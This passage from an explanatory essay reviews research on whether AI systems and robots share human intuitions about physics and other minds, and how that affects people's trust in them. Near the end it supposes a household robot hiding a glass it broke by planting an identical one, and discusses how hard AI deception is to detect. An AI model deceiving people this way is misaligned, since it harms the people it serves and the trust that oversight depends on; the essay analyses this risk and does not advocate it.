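where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the alternative. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to winning and losing and if that difference pushes the model towards "joyful". The researchers then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. On average, the overlap (shared neurons as a percentage of all the neurons in either set) was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains.

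In the smallest model, each set contained 1,311 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 260 of them, and two tasks from different domains shared roughly 80. Two random sets would share no more than about three, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than they would by chance.

The researchers next tested whether these neurons affect the answers. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, set their activity to what it would have been for the other version of the question.

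| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The effect for social reasoning was not statistically significant on its own, so the evidence is weakest for the domain closest to folk psychology. The separation also depends on counting only the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between them.

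Shared vocabulary might explain some of the grouping, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a much older model that fails the reasoning tasks, did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is a weak control, because GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a question, so the method had little to find. In a better control, grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, while the best measure of similar wording scored 0.39.

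The study gives good evidence that language models develop some specialised parts without being designed to. But this does not favour the modular view over that of Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik, since both allow for specialisation. The researchers assigned each task to a single domain, and none of the tasks requires inferring a preference from a climb. They based the domains on what is known about the brain, although many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner.

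Researchers could test the link directly with the same method, by asking a model about the girl and the wall while disrupting its physical-reasoning neurons. If the model uses those neurons to estimate her effort, it should get worse at inferring which ball she likes, but not at saying how Ali feels after winning.

### AGENT

An earlier test did require both kinds of knowledge. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 short animations of a simple shape moving among objects and obstacles. After watching how the shape behaves, a model has to rate how surprising a new video is. There are four kinds of scene:

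- **Goal preferences:** the shape has always gone to one of two objects. It is surprising if it now goes to the other.
- **Action efficiency:** it has jumped over a wall to reach its goal. It is surprising if it makes the same jump after the wall has gone.
- **Unobserved constraints:** it jumps while partly hidden by a screen. It is surprising if the screen then drops to reveal nothing that needed jumping over.
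- **Cost-reward trade-offs:** it has accepted and refused obstacles of various sizes, as in the experiment with infants. It is surprising if it later chooses the object for which it made less effort.

In the third kind, the observer has to infer an obstacle from the agent's effort, which reverses the wall example. *AGENT* includes ramps, bridges and platforms, so it requires more physical knowledge than the mazes in the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*.

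Shu and colleagues compared a planning-based model, BIPaCK, with a learned model, ToMnet-G. BIPaCK roughly rebuilds each scene in a physics engine and searches for the path that best balances reward against cost. It calculates cost from the force needed to move the shape. The further the shape strays from the predicted path, the higher the surprise. ToMnet-G adapts ToMnet to predict the path. The table shows how often each model rated the surprising video as more surprising, where guessing would score 50%.

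| Training | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of scene | 96% | 90% |
| One variant of a scene left out | 94% | 65% |
| One whole kind of scene left out | 94% | 71% |

Individual adults scored 91%. ToMnet-G did nearly as well on familiar scenes but much worse on new ones. In one variant, the surprising video showed the shape passing straight through a wall. Without this variant in its training data, ToMnet-G got only 5% of the variant's pairs right. It had apparently learned that agents take short paths, but not that walls stop them. BIPaCK was more accurate than ToMnet-G, and its accuracy across variants also followed people's more closely, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.06 for ToMnet-G.

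Shu and colleagues conclude that, to do as well as people, a model must learn or be given representations of how agents plan, including costs, rewards and physics. The results support this for the two models they compared, but don't rule out that another kind of model could succeed without such representations. Both models received the exact positions and sizes of everything in the scene. ToMnet-G learned only from these animations, so its failures are weak evidence about networks with much broader training.

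### DARPA's artificial infants

*AGENT* was part of the Machine Common Sense programme, which DARPA began funding in 2018. One branch tried to build systems that learn from experience as a child does, and the other tried to collect common sense from the web. The first branch covered objects, agents and places (meaning navigation). According to AFCEA's *NAVWAR Pacific Asks Oregon State to Look into Artificial Intelligence*, one team aimed to match the abilities of an 18-month-old.

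Developmental psychologists helped write the tests. In *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, Moore, Oakes and colleagues list 22 concepts to test, including "solid objects do not occupy the same space" and "agents act efficiently". At least one of these concepts, that agents know only what they have seen or experienced, requires both kinds of knowledge.

Their method changed one feature of a scene at a time. In a test of whether objects move along unbroken paths, an object crosses a room and may briefly vanish on the way. The object can slide straight across, change its distance from the viewer, or fly through the air. It can be familiar or new, and the room may or may not contain screens that hide part of its path. Each combination has a possible and an impossible version, making 24 conditions that can show where a system goes wrong.

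On average, the systems judged possible events more accurately when nothing hid the object, and did better when it moved in a straight line than when it was thrown. All of them were more likely to call a possible event impossible than the reverse. A system with this bias can look good at detecting violations because it tends to call any event impossible, so the evaluators also measured the systems' responses to scenes in which almost nothing happened.

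DARPA (2022) also reported progress with robots. One grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93% of the time, compared with 78% for existing methods. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk for several minutes with shifting loads such as sloshing liquid, where it had previously fallen at once. These results are useful for a robot carrying a glass of water, but neither task required the robot to work out what a person wanted or knew.

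*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a more recent test for robots, has the same limit. It also draws on infant research, but it tests only physical reasoning, object permanence and affordances, which are the actions that an object's shape makes possible. EnactToM, which is set in a simulated home, combines knowledge of other minds with limits on which rooms each agent can enter, but its agents do not have to judge effort. A robot could do well on both tests and still fail to infer that a child who climbs over a stair gate for one toy prefers it to another.

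## How these intuitions affect prediction and trust

People near a household robot have to predict it, just as it has to predict them. The diner needs to know whether it will take her plate if she leaves the table, and a guest in the hall needs to know which way it will turn. One argument for giving machines naive physics and folk psychology starts from this need:

1. People predict a machine partly by treating it as an agent that does what it believes will achieve its goals, and partly by generalising from what they have seen it do.
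2. Both methods assume that the machine's abilities go together as a person's do. Someone who can carry a full glass across a room can presumably tell that it will fall if she sets it down half over the edge.
3. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way, so it fails where people don't expect it to.
4. People then trust it too much in some situations and too little in others.

If the argument is right, people would find it easier to judge when to trust a machine that shared their everyday expectations, even if it were no more accurate overall. The evidence supports some steps in the argument much better than others.

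### Treating a machine as a rational agent

Most people would predict a chess program's next move better by assuming that it wants to win and will make the best move it can find than by reading its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. It extends folk psychology to anything whose behaviour it helps to predict. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), someone who takes the stance makes no claim about whether the system really has a mind.

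If that were the only requirement, almost any object would qualify. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and believes it is cold. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains Dennett's reply that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical thing or an artefact does. Someone who knows that a thermostat is a switch that closes at 19 degrees gains nothing by attributing a desire to it. But for a robot that can take thousands of different actions, "it wants the table clear and thinks she has finished" may be the only explanation short enough to use.

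People take the intentional stance towards AI with reservations. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) studied reactions to ironic remarks attributed to an AI and concluded that people treat the AI as a conversational partner but hesitate to credit it with real intentions. A partial stance is enough for the argument, because the diner can predict the robot from its apparent goals without thinking it has a mind.

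The diner's predictions may still be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the stance useful for language models but warns that the models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. For example, when an extra space in a prompt changed GPT-3.5's answer about the bag of popcorn, nobody could have predicted the change from the model's beliefs. The diner also has to guess what the robot perceives. She may assume it knows about a glass in plain view that its camera has missed.

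### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise about a machine's ability. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and ranged from law to tracking the positions of football players.

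For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and, after each stage, trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples. On pairs held back for testing, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether people would change their estimate, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A rule based only on whether the model being judged had answered correctly scored 0.60. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the two questions are about.

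BERT's predictions also suggest that failures matter more to people than successes. On average, BERT gave a 46% probability that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. If a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, people learn little about its chemistry, but if it gets the question wrong, they may doubt its chemistry too. This is a sensible way to judge another person, but it worked badly for Llama-2 70B, which calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at plain arithmetic. The model also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality but could not tell which of two simple stories described a clear wrong.

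When people misjudge what a model can do, a more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly judges the first model and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. If the user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

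To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared people's expectations with eight models' answers. Let $y$ be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ be the probability that people give to a correct answer. The score is

$$A = \frac{\sum \big[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\big]}{\sum \big[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much more it matters to expect the failures than the successes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, $\alpha$ is 99. Here are the scores for three of the models.

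| Model | User needs 50% | User needs 90% | User needs 95% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for errors was small and worst when it was largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

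The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. With $\alpha=99$, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the model on questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that they gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it failed, and the figure for Alpaca is about one percentage point lower. That difference is small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT used in place of people. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance, whatever they had seen, would score about the same for every model. There is stronger evidence that a single answer gives people little idea of where any of these models will fail.

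People may get better at predicting language models with practice. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that people generalise worse about language models than about other people, possibly because they have had much less experience with the models. The eight models tested are also old, so their particular mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Abilities that do not go together

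*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) tested the assumption in the second step more directly. It found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

Suppose a robot's skill at carrying glasses is two standard deviations above average. Someone who thinks that carrying and stacking skills correlate at 0.8 will expect it to be 1.6 standard deviations above average at stacking. If the true correlation is 0.2, the best guess is only 0.4. Overestimating the correlation makes the person far too confident in the robot's stacking, even if what they saw of its carrying was accurate.

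The video models in FlipTest can draw a convincing fall but cannot tell which box will fall, an extreme case of having one ability without a related one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes such unevenness to missing cognitive abilities, including common sense and an understanding of other minds. It argues that human intuitions about how AI behaviour generalises are badly wrong because AI lacks the processes that produce human performance. It considers reproducing those processes in machines as one remedy.

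A later experiment casts doubt on whether people need that remedy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves, and earn 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. The best bid for someone indifferent to risk is therefore the expected reward, which is 30 cents if they think the tool will succeed 60% of the time.

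The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because easy errors make a tool harder to predict. But average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen easy errors (23 cents) and people who had seen hard errors (25 cents), although the number of errors did matter.

| Errors in ten attempts | Best bid if that success rate continued | Average bid |
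|---|---|---|
| One | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| Three | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| Five | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column is calculated from the observed success rates. Bids fell by only 6 cents where those rates justified a fall of 20, and bids for the most reliable tool were furthest below the calculated value. Some of this shortfall probably reflects people's dislike of gambling or their doubts about their own descriptions.

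Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends on how well they expect it to perform, whether its pattern of errors matches what they expected beforehand, and how clearly they can see that pattern. A tool that fails on simple cases is surprising, but the pattern is easy to learn, so it may do little harm. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that people can predict a machine only if its abilities correlate in the same way as human abilities. Unexpected errors are more of a problem when they follow no pattern that a user could learn from a few examples, but the experiment did not test that case.

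### Whether machines judge as people judge

Another way to compare a machine's judgements with people's is to give both the same psychology experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *COGGYM* with 258 experiments from 100 papers. Most of the experiments involve everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame, what someone wants or where an object will go. They converted the experiments into a common format, so that people and models received closely matched instructions and questions, and tested 50 models on them, all released between April 2024 and April 2026.

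They measured model-human fit as $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the model's and people's average answers. For comparison, they split the human participants into two groups and measured how well the groups agreed, correcting for the smaller group sizes. They also measured how far the spread of a model's answers was from the human spread, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Text | Images | Video |
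|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's fit | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human agreement | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model's distance from the human spread | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance between groups of people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures look lower than the correlations reported for inverse planning and noisy simulation because they are squared. An $R^2$ of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and 0.43 to about 0.66.

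Of the five topics compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted people least well on physical reasoning, with an average fit of 0.33 with images and 0.24 with video. The reason may be partly visual, since the physical experiments tend to show complex, continuous scenes while many of the social ones use simple grids. Among models with public weights, larger ones fitted people better, but newer ones did not fit better than older ones of the same size, except slightly on video.

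A low fit doesn't mean that the model is wrong. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of two people deserves for an accident, and when there is one, people may get it wrong. The noiseless simulation of block towers, for example, was right about every tower by definition, yet its $R^2$ with people's ratings would be only 0.41, slightly below the best model's average on video. A model can also fit well while disagreeing with people. One that assigned twice as much blame as people do in every case would have an $R^2$ of 1. So would one whose ratings ran exactly opposite to theirs, because the correlation is squared. Measuring the distance between the spreads would reveal both mismatches.

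Wu and colleagues argue that the models' low fit to human answers is not because they outperform people. In the only 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, which was not a significant difference. The model's fit was highest where its accuracy was highest relative to people's. Eleven experiments are too few to settle this for the other 247. Noise in the human data is a less likely explanation for the low fit, because when 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers fitted the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the model.

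The study only partly supports the argument about trust. People who predict a model's conclusions from what they would conclude themselves will often be wrong, most of all about moving objects. But the study does not show that people do predict models this way, or that they would fail to learn how a model tends to respond if they used it every day.

### Too much trust and too little

Trust is well calibrated when people's confidence in a machine matches how reliable it is at the task in hand. How much reliability they need depends on the stakes. If a success is worth $G$ and a failure costs $L$, it makes sense to use the machine when its probability of success $p$ satisfies

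$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a diner saves 1 unit of effort when the robot carries her glass successfully and loses 9 units when it spills. She should let it carry the glass only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If she believes it succeeds 95% of the time but the true rate is 80%, she lets it carry the glasses and loses an average of 1 unit per glass. If she believes the rate is 80% but it is actually 95%, she carries them herself and misses an average gain of half a unit per glass.

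Several studies find that people trust AI too much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 46 of which it got right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's suggestions made people much more accurate on the questions it got right but did not help on those it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expected AI help to save them 68.5 seconds per task and that they misjudged the actual saving on both easy and difficult tasks.

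These results don't show that unfamiliar patterns of failure caused the misplaced trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other reasons, including that people with little time or attention may accept an answer because checking it is too much work. They would do the same with a confident colleague. Other evidence suggests that people can trust algorithms too little. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave up on simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers who erred.

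### Limits that go unstated

People can also trust a machine too much when they give it instructions. Someone who tells a robot to clear the table doesn't add "except the plate of anyone who is still eating", because any human helper would know that. No one could list every such exception, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. The more fluently a machine talks, the more background knowledge people are likely to assume it shares, and the fewer limits they will state.

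A similar incident happened on June 20, 2026, when an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Emergency crews had not closed off the scene with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote human operator guided it as it reversed out, and the crews then put cones across two of the three lanes.

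The cones showed what a driver would normally be expected to infer from the smoke. But the record describes only what the car did, which does not establish that it lacked knowledge about fires. The smoke may have kept the car's sensors from detecting the scene in time, and some human drivers might have driven in too.

An incident involving a Waymo robotaxi shows how easily people can blame the wrong thing. In January 2026 the car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". This was the right question, but the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and at least two of the others were ordinary passenger cars.

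### Brachman and Levesque's case

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Brachman and Levesque (2021) argue that no system described as autonomous should be deployed unless it has common sense. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday experience effectively to pursue ordinary goals. Knowing whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow is commonsense knowledge, but a program shows common sense only if it uses such knowledge at the right time to decide what to do.

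Brachman and Levesque think the right time to use common sense is usually when a routine breaks down. People brush their teeth and drive to work with little thought until something unusual happens. Common sense then offers a quick, plausible explanation or a next step, and slower analysis takes over only if that fails. Penguin Random House's page for their book, *Machines like Us*, gives the example of a self-driving car at a stuck traffic light. The car can follow lanes, avoid obstacles and plan routes, but none of these skills gets it moving. A human driver would soon realise what had happened and find a way round.

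Skill at routine tasks can mislead, because a passenger who has watched a car handle a hundred junctions has seen only what it does when its routines work. Brachman and Levesque complain that self-driving cars could not explain their actions to drivers or take advice, so people could not correct them.

Part of the case is dated, because its examples of brittle systems come from 2021 and earlier. Language models can now give reasons and accept corrections in ordinary language, though a plausible reason may not be what caused the behaviour. The two robotaxi incidents also suggest an alternative, which is for a person to supply common sense remotely. Remote help got the Zoox car out of the fire scene, but only after it had driven in. This approach works only if the machine detects something unusual in time to ask and the person answers correctly, so the machine must still decide when a routine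 no longer applies.

### Movement that people can read

Even a bystander who gives a robot no instructions has to work out what it is about to do. Roboticists call a robot's movement legible if a bystander can tell early what the robot is heading for. The bystander infers this by inverse planning, the same calculation used to identify the diner's destination.

Suppose a glass and a jug stand close together, and the diner thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either. The robot starts straight ahead with probability 0.5 if it is reaching for the glass and 0.45 if it is reaching for the jug. After a straight start, the diner's probability for the glass is only $0.5/(0.5+0.45)\approx 0.53$. If the robot instead swings its arm wide on the side of the glass, which it does with probability 0.2 when reaching for the glass but only 0.02 when reaching for the jug, her probability for the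 glass rises to $0.2/0.22\approx 0.91$.

The wide swing is less efficient and harder to predict in advance, but it reveals the goal sooner. To choose it, a robot must estimate what an onlooker will infer from each movement. This is a better argument for folk psychology in machines than a general appeal to trust. A simpler solution may be good enough, though. A light shining on the glass would give the same information if everyone knew what it meant.

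Drivers and riders judge whether the car ahead is about to slow partly by looking for a reason, such as a pedestrian. In March 2025 Zoox recalled software that it said "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, and that three of these caused injuries. According to NHTSA's records, in one of the incidents behind the recall, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly and hit a Zoox test car from behind. When a car brakes for a collision nobody else expects, a rider behind it sees no reason to slow down. But the records don't cover what the riders expected, and following too closely causes such crashes with human drivers too.

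Machines also mispredict what people will do. After a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, NHTSA (2025) reported that a Zoox car might wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls this an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 miles an hour. A driver who creeps forward and stops may be waiting or may be about to pull out. At 40 miles an hour a car covers about 18 metres a second, so a prediction that rules out one of these possibilities too early leaves little room to recover. A prediction could be safe without resembling a human one, as long as it kept both possibilities open.

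### Trusting a machine on its record

People use calculators without asking whether the devices share their intuitions about numbers. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else, yet people rely on them without hesitation. On this view, people can trust a robot that has a good record and clear instructions about what it is for, whether or not it has common sense.

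Researchers are trying to extend this approach to general-purpose machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes how to build an "ability profile" of an AI model and use it to predict the model's performance on untested tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) explains the principle with the example of an athlete who can jump two metres and will therefore fail at three. An assessor rates how much memory, perception or reasoning a task demands and compares this with what the system can do. An uneven profile then doesn't mislead the assessor, who has measured the gaps instead of guessing them from one strong result.

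This is a good reply to the second step of the argument because it shows that people could predict a very unhuman machine, provided that someone measures it well and users consult the results. But there are practical limits. To be 95% sure that a robot spills fewer than one glass in 1,000, its maker would need about 3,000 trials without a spill, since $0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$. The trials would also have to resemble conditions in the homes where people will use the robot. A record from empty corridors is little help in predicting what it will do in a kitchen with a toddler, and a record may not include a fire scene without cones. A calculator avoids this problem because its buttons allow only the kind of input it can handle.

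Helping bystanders predict a robot's behavior is harder than helping users. The robot's owner can read its profile, but a dinner guest has to rely on the intentional stance and on what the robot has done since the guest arrived.

### Human manners without human judgement

A machine that behaves like a person may attract more trust than it deserves. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to see a system as human-like if they can talk to it in ordinary language. If they also expect it to have a person's range of abilities, they will misjudge it wherever its abilities differ from a person's.

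A supporter of common sense in machines can reply that this objection is about a robot's manners, while the argument is about its judgement. A robot that has a friendly voice but doesn't know that glasses fall is dangerous because its voice leads people to expect knowledge it lacks. Designers can supply that knowledge, but it is often much easier to change the voice or have the robot tell people plainly what it cannot do.

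Human-like judgement also has a drawback, because a machine that makes the same mistakes as people cannot catch them. Suppose a person and a machine each miss 10% of the hazards in a kitchen. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. If the machine overlooks exactly what the person overlooks, that figure rises to 10%, and the person will find the machine's agreement reassuring. A robot should therefore model what people expect without always making the same predictions itself.

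### Predictable, competent and well-meaning

People use "trust" for several different judgements, and one can be true of a system when another is not. A kitchen clock that is always ten minutes slow is inaccurate but predictable, so its owner can still use it by adding ten minutes. A chess program that beats its owner is competent, though the owner cannot predict its moves. A shopping assistant that always recommends its maker's products may be predictable and skilful without serving the shopper's interests.

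The experiments on generalisation examine whether people can tell where a machine is competent, and CogGym examines whether a machine's judgements match people's. Neither gives evidence about the machine's goals. Naive physics and folk psychology may make a machine more competent and easier to predict, but they don't give it good intentions.

Folk psychology can make bad intentions more harmful. Suppose the robot breaks the diner's glass while she is at the door. If the robot keeps track of what she believes, it can work out that putting an identical glass in the same place will keep her from noticing. A robot that represented only objects could not form this plan. GPT-5's success in the belief-planning tasks shows that a language model can make such plans when asked, but not that it would make them unasked.

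A machine needs folk psychology to help people as well as to deceive them, so leaving it out would not solve the problem. The robot can warn a dinner guest that she is about to miss her train only if it infers that she has not noticed the time. A machine can also give people false beliefs without modelling their minds, by confidently stating wrong answers, but folk psychology lets it choose what to say or leave unsaid to mislead a particular person.

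It is difficult to tell whether a machine is doing this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* distinguishes strategic deception from the reflexive kind, and notes that telling them apart depends on what the system believes. If the robot says that the glass is in the dishwasher when it is in the bin, it may be lying or mistaken. The diner could ask it to fetch the glass and watch where it goes, just as an onlooker could learn where Sally thinks her marble is by watching where she looks for it. But this test assumes that the robot has one stable belief about the glass. If its beliefs depend on context, it might go to the bin when asked for the glass even though it did not intend to deceive her when it said "dishwasher".
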